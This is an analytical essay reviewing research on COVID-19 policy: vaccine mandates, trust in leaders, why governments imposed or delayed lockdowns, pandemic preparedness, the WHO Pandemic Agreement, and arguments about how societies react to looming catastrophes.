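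Many people changed their minds without any compulsion. *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior*, which followed the same people in Poland, reports that 20% of those who had rejected vaccination were later vaccinated, as were 56% of the undecided. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) surveyed 2,018 people in Germany three times between spring 2020 and May 2021. Only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination every time, but 16.5% opposed a mandate every time. Three quarters of those consistent opponents of a mandate were willing to be vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey, so an early mandate might have turned some temporary doubters into firm opponents.

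By late July 2021, around the time certificates were introduced, nearly three quarters of German adults had had a first dose, so a mandate could put off fewer people who would have chosen vaccination themselves. The survey suggests that a mandate at that point would have turned about as many undecided people in favour of vaccination as against it. The case against compulsion is therefore strongest at the start of a campaign, when most people have not yet had the chance to act voluntarily.

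An order can also affect different people in opposite ways. An experiment by Tali Goren and colleagues found that both rewards and penalties made hesitant people more willing to get vaccinated, but made people who already planned to less willing. Penalties discouraged this second group more than rewards did.

The damage may not show up until the government next needs people's cooperation. Suppose 70 people out of 100 get vaccinated willingly and a certificate requirement persuades another eight. If the requirement also annoys one in ten of the 70 into refusing a voluntary booster the following winter, the government gains eight first doses and loses seven boosters. Nobody has shown that certificates did this, but studies that ended within a few months of the announcement or counted only first doses could not have detected it.

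### What leaders do and say

In May 2020, British newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven his family about 260 miles from London to Durham during the lockdown, when his wife was ill and he feared he would be too. He refused to resign, and the prime minister defended him.

*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) used surveys of more than 40,000 people, which had begun before the Cummings story was reported. Confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell sharply in England from the day of the first reports and had not recovered about three weeks later. Confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments did not fall in the same way, so general weariness with the pandemic probably does not explain the drop in England.

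It is harder to show that people in England then obeyed the rules less, because the government was relaxing the lockdown during the same weeks and people would have gone out more anyway. Trust correlates only modestly with compliance, so even a large loss of confidence might have changed behaviour only slightly.

In March 2020, Brazil's President Jair Bolsonaro greeted supporters at a rally against health advice, then compared COVID-19 to a "little flu" on national television. Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2023), in *More than Words*, used phone location data to compare places that had voted heavily for him with places that had not. After he dismissed the danger, people in pro-Bolsonaro areas kept their distance less than people elsewhere. The change was greatest where local media were more widespread and where more people were evangelical Christians, a group that largely supported him.

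His opponents and supporters differed in other ways, but those differences existed before he spoke, so they cannot easily explain a sudden change afterwards. Trust in him seems to have made his supporters less careful, much as surveys suggest trust in Donald Trump did in the United States.

Leaders who play down a danger may also make later orders less effective. Schmelz suspected that early reassurance from governments in Brazil, Britain, China and the United States had reduced the trust they would need when they introduced restrictions. Openness may have the opposite effect. *Compliance with COVID-19 preventive policies and governmental transparency* (2024) reports an experiment with 722 Taiwanese students in which disclosure of information was associated with greater compliance, and trust in the government accounted for the link. But the students were reading about a policy in an experiment,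 so the result may not apply to a public that has already been misled.

### How long the effects lasted

Few of these studies followed people for more than a few months.

| What changed | Longest follow-up | Result by then |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' holiday videos | A few two-week periods | The fall in infections was mostly confined to the first two weeks measured |
| Swedish payments for a first dose | 50 days | Uptake still about 4 points higher |
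| Canadian certificates | 5 to 13 weeks | Most of the extra vaccinations had not simply come early |
| Certificates in France, Italy and Germany | About five months | Vaccination still higher than estimated without certificates |
| Bangladesh mask programme | About five months | Mask-wearing 10 points higher, compared with 29 at first |

A gain in vaccination is easier to keep than a gain in mask-wearing. Nobody can undo an injection, so the gain can disappear only if the comparison group catches up. People have to choose to wear a mask every day, which is consistent with two thirds of the effect in Bangladesh having faded within five months.

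The longest-lasting effect on behaviour in an epidemic came from a programme unrelated to epidemics. *Building Resilient Health Systems* (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that began in government clinics in Sierra Leone about two years before Ebola arrived. In some areas, residents met clinic staff to agree on improvements and monitor them. In others, the best-performing staff received awards. More patients used these clinics in the following year, and when Ebola came, people nearby were more likely to report symptoms and seek treatment. Fewer people died of Ebola, especially where residents had monitored their clinic.

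## Why and when governments intervene

In March 2020 most rich countries closed schools, banned large gatherings and restricted movement within about two weeks of one another, although some had far worse outbreaks than others. Political scientists have since tried to explain why governments acted when they did, and why a few held back.

Much of this research relies on the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which Hale, Angrist and colleagues (2021) describe in *A global panel database of pandemic policies*. Its contributors recorded the rules in more than 180 countries day by day. Their stringency index summarises the main restrictions as the average of nine scores from 0 to 100. Eight scores cover rules on schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, staying at home, domestic travel and travel from abroad, and the ninth covers public information campaigns. The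 table shows how the score for staying at home works.

| Rule on staying at home | Score | Points added to the overall index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Advice, whole country | 33 | 3.7 |
| Order with exceptions, one region only | 50 | 5.6 |
| Order with exceptions, whole country | 67 | 7.4 |
| Order with almost no exceptions, whole country | 100 | 11.1 |

Moving from national advice to a national order, a step central to arguments about Sweden, adds less than 4 points to the 100-point index. The index also records only the rules, not whether police enforced them or people obeyed. It is therefore a good guide to when a government reacted, but it doesn't measure well how far the government relied on compulsion.

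### Following other governments

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examined when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted restrictions such as lockdowns and school closures. It found that other countries' earlier decisions strongly influenced each government. In a summary of the work, the researchers say neighbours' decisions seem to have affected the timing more than the state of the epidemic did.

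Governments had good reasons to watch each other. In early March, ministers did not know how deadly the virus was or how far it had spread, and they could infer something about what a neighbouring country's experts believed from its closures. Copying is also politically safer, because a minister is less likely to lose her job over a mistake that other governments made too.

When governments copy each other, their consensus looks better informed than it is. Suppose 30 countries lock down, 27 of them only because the first three did. A minister in the 31st country sees 30 governments in agreement, although only three have weighed the evidence for themselves. If the first three were wrong, the other 27 repeat their error.

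Governments that seem to be imitating each other may also be reacting to the same news. Every government saw the pictures from Italian hospitals, and the World Health Organization (WHO) described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. Neighbouring countries also tend to have related outbreaks, because people travel between them. Researchers can adjust for recorded cases, but so few people were tested that month that the records are a bad measure of what governments feared. Imitation probably explains part of the similarity, but it is hard to say how much.

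### Elections and rights

Sebhatu and colleagues also found that stronger democracies reacted more slowly to the pandemic but were more sensitive to what other countries did. In *Rights and Deaths*, Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020) connect democracies' slower reactions with rights. A government whose citizens are used to moving and meeting freely loses more political support by stopping them, so it waits until the danger is clearer.

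Comparing how quickly democracies and dictatorships respond to outbreaks may make dictatorships look faster than they are, because the count usually starts from the first cases a government admits to. In Wuhan, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in early January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new illness. The authorities sealed off the city about three weeks later, on 23 January. Once Chinese leaders decided to act, they did so with a force that few democracies could match. But officials who fear punishment for bad news have a reason to hide it, and a count of days from the first reported case to the first lockdown leaves out the resulting delay.

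*Electoral concerns reduce restrictive measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2021) found that leaders who could run for re-election imposed less stringent rules when the election was closer. The likely reason is economic, since closing shops hurts their owners immediately, and they may still be angry on election day.

The evidence for this is stronger than a simple comparison of countries before and after elections, because it also compares leaders who could stand again with those who could not. If campaign rallies or a distracted civil service were the cause, rules should have been looser before any election, whether or not the leader could stand again. Most election dates were also set long before the virus appeared, so the epidemic cannot have determined them. But few countries had an election in the right period, so a few unusual leaders could affect the result.

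### The approval that leaders gained

Leaders who held back for fear of losing votes may have misjudged the public, at least at first. In *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support*, Bol, Giani and colleagues (2021) used a survey already under way in 15 western European countries in March 2020 to compare people who answered shortly before their country locked down with people who answered shortly after. Those who answered after were somewhat more likely to say they would vote for the party of the prime minister or president, and they trusted the government more.

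Another difference between the two groups is that the second answered when more people were ill. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic* describes a Dutch study that interviewed the same people repeatedly and reached a different conclusion. It found that trust rose with the number of infections and that the lockdown itself had no additional effect. Another study in the review found that Italy's lockdown raised support for governments in countries that had not locked down. Those governments could hardly have earned this support by locking down, so frightened people may have rallied behind whoever was in charge.

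In Spain, by contrast, people who had caught COVID-19, or whose friends or family had, trusted politicians less. A leader might therefore benefit from public alarm early in an epidemic but lose support as more voters, or their friends and family, get sick.

These findings are compatible with the one about elections. Approval rose within days, when fear was at its height. A leader with an election in six months has to think about voters who by then will have lost income and may be less afraid. Also, no one could know in early March that a lockdown would be popular, because no democracy had tried a national one before Italy did.

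### Confidence as a cause of delay

In the European Union, countries with more trust, both in politicians and in other people, seem to have adopted coronavirus restrictions later, according to a study by Toshkov, Yesilkagit and Carroll reported in *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*. Toshkov and colleagues also found that more effective governments reacted more slowly, and suggested that their apparent capacity had given ministers false confidence. Besley and Dray's finding that trusting countries made more use of voluntary measures is consistent with this.

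Britain and the United States had particular reason to feel confident, because the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and Britain second. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared such scores with infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. The scores did not predict which countries would do well, but trust did. The paper estimated that, if the link with trust were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented 13% of the world's infections, and raising people's trust in each other to that level would have prevented 40%.

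That is a big assumption, and these comparisons are between whole countries, which differ in many ways. The PsyCorona survey found no clear evidence that people took more precautions in countries with higher average trust in government. A later analysis involving some of the index's developers found that better-prepared countries did have fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age and under-reporting. We can conclude only that a high score did not guarantee that a government would use the capacity it had.

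### Why Sweden chose advice

Sweden is the clearest exception to the pattern of imitation, since its Nordic neighbours all closed much more than it did. Trust explains part of the difference, but Denmark and Norway are trusting countries too. Sweden's constitution may also be part of the explanation.

In most countries ministers direct the civil service, but Sweden's national agencies are separate from the ministries, and the constitution bars ministers from telling an agency how to decide an individual case or apply a law. The Public Health Agency therefore had an unusually strong position, and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the public face of the response. He and his colleagues expected a long epidemic and wanted measures that people could keep up.

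Swedish law also made a lockdown difficult. The constitution does not provide for a state of emergency in peacetime, and it protects freedom of movement, which only a law passed by parliament can limit. The existing law on infectious diseases relied first on each person's duty to avoid infecting others. It let doctors isolate a person who might be infected but gave nobody the power to confine a healthy population.

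Sweden still had options beyond advice. Its parliament could legislate quickly, and in January 2021 a new law gave the government power to restrict shops and other businesses. A comparison with Denmark shows how much depends on who makes the decision. In March 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, closed the schools even though the country's health authority had not recommended going that far. Swedish ministers mostly left the matter to their experts. Sweden's official commission later criticised them for depending so heavily on one agency's judgement and said the government should have taken the lead itself.

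An agency run by specialists is less exposed to panic, electoral pressure and pressure to copy other governments. In this case, the pressure to copy may have led to more deaths in the first wave.

### British doubts about the public

British ministers delayed partly because of a forecast about how people would behave. On 9 March 2020 Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that if the government acted too early, people would become fatigued and find the measures hard to keep up. This became known as the "behavioural fatigue" argument. Within a week, hundreds of behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking what evidence supported it.

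The argument assumes that people can tolerate strict rules for only a limited time. Even if that is true, it does not by itself justify waiting. Suppose daily infections double every three and a half days without a lockdown and halve every two weeks with one, and the government wants to reduce them to 1,000. If it locks down when there are 16,000 infections a day, the lockdown has to last eight weeks, or four halvings. If it waits another week, infections reach 64,000 a day and the lockdown has to last 12 weeks. A public that can tolerate only ten weeks of lockdown would therefore reach the target only if the government acted early.

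The advice made more sense under the plan Britain had at the time. The government initially aimed to slow the epidemic rather than stop it, and expected infections to continue until many people were immune. Under that plan, strict rules are most useful around the peak, when hospitals are fullest, and imposing them early may exhaust people's patience before then. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that by 13 March there were clearly several times more cases than earlier estimates had suggested, and that slowing the spread would not keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. The plan then had to change, which removed the case for waiting.

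The forecast's origin is difficult to trace. The government had a committee of behavioural scientists, SPI-B, and separate behavioural teams in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street. Hallett (2025), the Inquiry's chair, concluded in its full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, that this arrangement left nobody clearly accountable for the advice on fatigue, and that the government made too little use of SPI-B. She also quotes the co-chair of the government's modelling committee, who described its links with SPI-B as "non-existent initially". At first, therefore, the people forecasting infections were not working with the people who studied behaviour, although forecasts of infections and of behaviour depended on each other.

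A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) argues that officials had come to see the public as part of the problem because they thought people were biased and bad at judging risk, especially in a crisis. A government that takes this view will try to steer people instead of reasoning with them, and may delay a measure because it doubts they will obey. The criticism is slightly oversimplified, because people did later tire of restrictions, although more slowly than the advisers feared.

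If ministers hold back a rule because they expect people to break it, nobody finds out whether people would have obeyed it.

### Other reasons for the British delay

Other reasons may have mattered more than fatigue. The Inquiry also blames a shortage of tests, misleading assurances from the health department and a general belief that the country was well prepared. Scottish and Northern Irish ministers seem to have felt little urgency. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, they discussed the virus only under "any other business" at their meetings until late February.

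Other countries' decisions had an effect here too, this time in favour of waiting. Imitation speeds up a government's response when neighbouring countries have acted, but slows it when they have not. The BBC reports the Inquiry's finding that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containing the virus, and thought it best to wait for the WHO.

The failures of autumn 2020 are harder to excuse, because by then ministers knew how fast the virus could spread and that most people would obey a lockdown. The Inquiry found that the British, Welsh and Northern Irish governments again acted too late, too weakly or for too short a time. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" began on 23 October. In Northern Ireland, advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions and ministers agreed to four. Scotland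 acted quickly with local measures, and its cases grew more slowly. When the faster-spreading Alpha variant appeared late in the year, all four governments waited until infections reached a critical level before acting.

A mistaken belief about public obedience can explain one delay, but not several more after events had disproved it. Ministers more likely delayed each time because acting would certainly do immediate harm, while the harm from waiting was uncertain and would come later.

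### How many lives the delay cost

The Inquiry estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. This estimate comes from modelling published in 2021, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. In that study, Knock, Whittles and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that the earlier date would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their 95% range for the 25,600 figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown could have saved from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. The Inquiry's summary gives only the central figure.

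Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that two academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected in February 2026 that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They have a point about the presentation, because "would have" is too strong for an event that did not happen and a range this wide.

The calculation assumes that people would have obeyed a lockdown order on 16 March as fully as they did on 24 March, but they had seen a week less of frightening news and might have obeyed less. Simon Wood's reconstruction suggests that infections were already falling before the lockdown. If so, an earlier order would have replaced some precautions that people were about to take anyway. The estimate also stops on 1 July 2020. People who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the winter, so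 an earlier lockdown might have postponed some deaths instead of preventing them, although the start of vaccination that December limits how many.

Because infections were growing so fast in mid-March, these objections affect the size of the estimate much more than its direction.

### Responding and preparing

Governments that were slow to respond to COVID-19 in March 2020 still did far more that spring than in the years before. Healy and Malhotra (2009) offer an explanation in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They compared county-level results of American presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 in later damage.

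People who receive disaster relief know they need it and can see who sent it, but a flood wall that works leaves no disaster for them to notice. Short terms in office also weaken a leader's incentive to prepare. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, a leader with a four-year term has about an 8% chance of facing one. In the other 92% of cases, she pays for preparation that only her successors can use. A selfish leader will therefore underspend even when she knows the investment is worthwhile.

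The study is a limited guide to pandemics because American floods and hurricanes are frequent and local, and their victims can compare their relief payments with other people's. Voters may also fail to reward preparation because they never hear about it, in which case publicity could help. Still, the incentive the study describes probably exists wherever leaders depend on votes.

British spending fits the pattern. Hallett contrasts Public Health England's budget of £287 million in 2019/20 with the £37 billion the government allocated to test and trace, about 130 times as much. The comparison is not quite fair, because the second sum was for a national emergency over two years, and the programme did not spend all of it. But the agency had no standing capacity to expand into a national testing system, and building one during an epidemic is bound to be slow and expensive. Patrick Vallance, then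 the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that a country should pay for public health science as it pays for an army, which has to be ready in peacetime.

Preparedness also declines as people forget. A review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic warned that the government was not making good use of its behavioural advisers. Ten years later it had the same problem. When mpox (then called monkeypox) spread in Britain in 2022, modellers, doctors and behavioural experts were again working separately.

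### When governments do too much

The voters Healy and Malhotra studied give governments an incentive to do too little before a disaster, but other incentives may lead governments to do too much once it has begun. Most of the arguments about these incentives come from public choice, the branch of economics that studies politicians and officials as people with interests of their own.

Boettke and Powell (2021) argue in *The political economy of the COVID-19 pandemic* that the usual case for lockdowns assumed governments know more and have better motives than they really do. Suppose a minister has to decide whether to keep schools closed for another term. If she opens them and a teacher dies, the newspapers will name him. If she keeps them closed, thousands of children may read less well at 15, but nobody will be able to tell which children the closure harmed. She can expect more blame for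 the death even if the harm to the children is greater, so she has a reason to be stricter than a fair weighing of the two would justify.

Emergency powers may also outlast the emergency. Linköping University (2020) reports that by May 2020 more than 100 countries had introduced laws that harmed democratic processes. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, judged that up to 82 countries faced a considerable or medium risk of lasting damage. This forecast was made before anyone knew how long the pandemic would last, and it does not show that the damage happened. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejects the criticism that Britain was wrong to lock down in March 2020, but it also calls for time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to parliament on their use.

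In 1976 the United States overreacted to a new strain of swine flu. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of it in February, and the government, fearing a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. The virus never spread beyond the base. The vaccine caused Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one in every 100,000 people who received it, and officials stopped the programme in December. They had been right to produce the vaccine, since waiting for proof of a pandemic would have left no time to make it. But they could have stored it until the virus began to spread, as some experts had suggested.

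Public choice theory is better at explaining mistakes than at predicting which mistake a government will make, because fear of blame can make a minister too strict and an approaching election can make her too lax. Britain's record in 2020 is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards overreaction. But a government can also make both errors, acting too late in the first weeks and then keeping some rules too long.

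### Disease control between countries

States face two different problems when they try to control disease together, and they call for different remedies.

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because one country's failure can undo it. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. The virus then spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries that had eliminated it. If each of 190 countries has a 99% chance of eliminating a disease, and their chances are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is only about 15%. Each country benefits from eliminating the disease if the others do, so none gains by holding out. The weakest places usually lack money, peace or public trust, so richer countries have a selfish reason to pay for vaccination there.

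Withholding news of a new virus is closer to ordinary free-riding, because a country that shares the news may suffer for it. South Africa's scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A similar concern led Indonesia to stop sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories in 2007. It argued that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Its refusal put everyone at risk, but it helped bring about a 2011 agreement among WHO members that companies using the organisation's network of flu laboratories would have to promise something in return, such as a share of their vaccines.

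### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is an attempt to extend that bargain to other diseases. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that share. The Agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination, so each state still decides what its citizens have to do.

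WHO members left the details of this exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they have not finished. No country can sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they do, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The Agreement then needs 60 ratifications to come into force. Negotiators missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and asked for up to another year. At the end of another round of talks in November 2026, they were still aiming for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

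The main dispute is about who may use the genetic sequences and on what terms. Richer countries want users to be able to download them anonymously, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries object that this would make it impossible to ensure that users share the benefits in return. A company no longer needs a physical sample to design a vaccine, so if nobody knows who downloaded a sequence, the country that supplied it cannot show that a particular company owes it anything.

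Speed is a strong argument for open access. Scientists in China and Australia put the genome of the COVID-19 virus online around 10 January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But registering a user's name takes minutes, and many scientists already accept that condition from GISAID, a widely used database of virus sequences. The objection to anonymity therefore seems reasonable. An enforceable contract for every user is a more serious obstacle, since companies might argue over its terms while an epidemic spreads.

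Negotiators also disagree about which pathogens the system should cover. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still discussing whether to list the pathogens and whether to leave out influenza, which the 2011 arrangement already covers. The report comes from the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Some delegations told the network that, given the stakes, there was no reason to rush. Their caution is understandable, because each side fears being bound to a bad bargain. It also shows how preparation loses its urgency, since the same governments adopted restrictions within days when the virus was in their own hospitals.

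The United States will not be part of the Agreement. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO and ended American participation in the talks on the Agreement. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. The United States had been the organisation's largest single funder, contributing almost $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023. It fitted Olson's description of a member that carries more than its share of the costs, and an arrangement that relies on such a member is very vulnerable to its departure.

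American officials complained that the WHO had mishandled COVID-19 and that other countries, China in particular, paid too little. The second complaint is about free-riding, but by leaving the WHO the United States may become a free-rider too, since it will still benefit if other countries detect an outbreak early and contain it. It may also learn of outbreaks later than it would have as a member. The more immediate difficulty for the Agreement is that several of the largest vaccine makers are American. They can still sign contracts with the WHO, but their government will not be obliged to encourage them, and in an emergency it could try to keep their vaccines at home.

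## The argument that a strong late reaction will limit other catastrophes

Governments that had neglected to prepare for a pandemic still closed schools, shops and borders within weeks of becoming alarmed. Martin (2020), in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (existential risks), saw this as modestly good news about other dangers. He published the essay that June on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and threats to humanity. He acknowledged that most governments had planned badly and moved slowly, but the force of their eventual reaction surprised him.

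His argument amounts to this:

- Premise 1: In February and early March 2020, forecasters underestimated how strongly people and governments would react to COVID-19.
- Premise 2: The reaction came from a general aversion to imminent danger, which is strong but brief and does not produce planning.
- Premise 3: The same aversion will act in other catastrophes if there is some warning.
- Conclusion: The worst outcomes are less likely than our poor record of preparation suggests.

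Martin called this strong late reaction the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, after a line in a Terry Pratchett novel that means "we who are about to die don't want to".

Martin's evidence for premise 1 is a set of written predictions. On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, expected half the world to catch the virus and 190 to 760 million people to die. On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned that governments should not have high hopes if they copied only a few surface features of China's policy. Within about two months, countries from Germany to New Zealand had copied some of those features and suppressed their first waves. Martin puts R at 0.6 to 0.8 during the European lockdowns and thinks it was seldom much above 1.5 even where governments did little.

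### Sleepwalk bias

*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) had described the same forecasting error four years earlier. Sleepwalk bias is the tendency to expect people to walk into a disaster without trying to avoid it. One of Schubert's examples is Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution.

Schubert gives two reasons why people underestimate the reaction to a coming catastrophe. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. A warning may have little effect because everyone expects somebody to act, whereas a flat prediction of disaster is more alarming and may prove false because people believed it. Schubert adds that optimistic predictions can also defeat themselves. Officials who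 relied on a strong late reaction would have less reason to prepare.

Readers replied with disasters that people did walk into. Europe's diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, yet its crew did not fill the lifeboats. Schubert answered that he had never denied such cases, and claimed only that people expect them too often. He later listed five circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely:

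- The catastrophe arrives too fast.
- People cannot easily see whether it is coming.
- They can see it, but it does not seem urgent enough to override their other concerns.
- Conflict or free-riding prevents them from acting together.
- The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

### Whether forecasters were too pessimistic

The forecasts of deaths are weaker evidence for premise 1 than they look. Wei Dai's figures imply a fatality rate of 5% to 20% among infected people. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) used a worldwide estimate of about 0.46%. If half the world were infected, that rate would give about 18 million deaths, not far above the 15 million excess deaths that the World Health Organization estimated for 2020 and 2021. The forecast could therefore have overestimated how deadly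 the virus was while being roughly right about how far it would spread.

Martin recognised this problem. Early data had suggested that 10% to 20% of infected people would need a hospital bed, but he later calculated that the British figure was about 2.3%. He also thought that the virus would have killed around 2% of those infected if hospitals had been unable to cope. On that assumption, about 78 million people would have died if half the world's population had caught it, so the reaction may still have prevented a great many deaths.

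Predictions about policy avoid this difficulty, since the severity of the virus cannot explain why people thought lockdowns would be impossible. But Martin overstates one of his examples when he says that behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain people would not obey a strict lockdown. At least some advisers disagreed. The Behavioural Insights Team, which advised the government, says it was fairly confident that people would encourage each other to comply, although it said this only after people had complied. The related idea of "behavioural fatigue" did not come from the government's committee of behavioural scientists, according to Robert West, a committee member quoted in The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*.

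Other forecasters were too optimistic. Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. They asked how many people in the country would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 30,000 and the public's was 20,000, but the official count reached 75,346. Each participant gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Only 36% of the experts' ranges contained it. In an earlier German survey, deaths passed the median forecast for the whole year within 16 days.

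*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey from March 2020, also found that people in Britain underestimated how large the pandemic would be and how long it would last. These results show that forecasters were not generally too pessimistic, but they don't refute premise 1, because someone can underestimate both how hard a government will act and how much damage its delay has already done.

Martin chose his examples after he knew what had happened, and many came from a community that was unusually worried about catastrophes. Using dated predictions was still better than relying on memory because, as *Cognitive biases* explains, people who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. A fair test would collect a representative sample of forecasts, as one of Schubert's readers suggested. In the comments on Martin's essay, Schubert quoted an economist friend who had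 predicted on 9 March 2020 that most rich countries would avoid very high mortality, "but only due to drastic measures". That forecast is impressive, but it was also picked out afterwards.

Averted disasters are hard to count too. Many computers in the 1990s stored years as two digits and could have failed when 2000 began, but engineers fixed most of them in time. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pandemic Ethics* (2020) points out that some systems failed anyway, and that more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome test results. Yet many people now remember the problem as hype. Schubert counts it as an averted disaster, but it is poor evidence that a strong late reaction limits catastrophes, because engineers knew the deadline and began work years earlier.

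### Self-protection as the cause

One of Martin's readers offered a simpler explanation than a general aversion to danger. People stayed at home to protect themselves, and others benefited too. This would also explain why most governments and people did so little in January and February, when few Europeans or Americans had much to gain from isolating. If the reader is right, people may react less strongly to dangers from which they cannot protect themselves. This is the strongest objection to the essay, and Martin admitted elsewhere in the comments that he had not discussed free-riding.

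Much of the evidence supports the objection, since Americans stayed away from shops whether or not the law required it. But self-protection doesn't fully explain why people were cautious, because those who cared more about the vulnerable also took precautions more seriously.

The objection also has to explain why governments acted. A minister who closes schools may fear blame, but he isn't trying to avoid infection himself. His country still keeps most of the benefit, because most of the people it saves in the short run are its own. It can also lock down without waiting for its neighbours. Self-interest therefore favoured action by states as well as individuals, which is not true of every global danger.

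Martin quotes a partial reply from the philosopher Will MacAskill, who argued before the pandemic that a large country has reason to spend trillions on reducing the risk of human extinction, even if it cares only about its own people. Suppose the United States has 300 million people and values each life saved at $10 million. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 3 million American lives on average, worth $30 trillion. Other countries would benefit without paying, but the spending would still be an excellent bargain for the United States.

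This reply works for risks that one country can reduce alone. It is less convincing when the country needs others to cooperate, or when it must give up a military or commercial advantage that its rivals keep. It is also about what a government has reason to spend, which can be far more than it actually spends.

### How much warning is enough

Martin accepts that a strong late reaction would not always suffice. He thought the measures of March 2020 would have worked perfectly despite the delay if the virus had spread half as fast, but would clearly have failed if its initial reproduction number had been 8. The table shows why, assuming that infections rise and fall in proportion to contacts and that people react after four rounds of infection, or a little over three weeks.

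| R before anyone reacts | Growth in new infections during the delay | Cut in contacts needed to stop growth | R after people cut contacts by 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16-fold | 50% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 81-fold | 67% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 4,096-fold | 87.5% | 2 |

A 75% cut in contacts brings R from 3 down to 0.75, about what Europe achieved. Against a virus with an R of 8, the same cut leaves infections doubling every round of transmission, and they will already have multiplied thousands of times during the delay. Between these cases, a modest increase in the danger can make a late reaction fail where it would otherwise have succeeded.

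The timing of the reaction is also hard to predict. Martin thinks that early in 2020 many people were privately worried but took everyone else's calm as a sign that the danger was small, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Even experts who warned of the danger did so mildly, to avoid causing panic. Such a public can change from indifference to alarm within days, without any important new information, but nobody can rely on this happening in time.

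The reaction does not last either. Martin expected people to relax whenever the threat receded and become more cautious when deaths rose, which would hold R near 1. He also thought any government planning would add to the public's own efforts, which is too optimistic because successful rules partly replace voluntary caution.

Nearly everyone eventually caught the virus, according to *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, an essay written almost six years after the pandemic. If so, the reaction mainly delayed infections, which was still very valuable because vaccines became available within a year.

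### Unfamiliar dangers and hasty measures

People may react less to dangers unlike any they know. Martin suggests that disease arouses old instincts such as disgust, while nuclear war or an AI system beyond human control might not. *Cognitive biases* notes that people often treat the worst hazard they have experienced as the worst that can happen, so a town protected from small floods may build on land that a large flood will cover.

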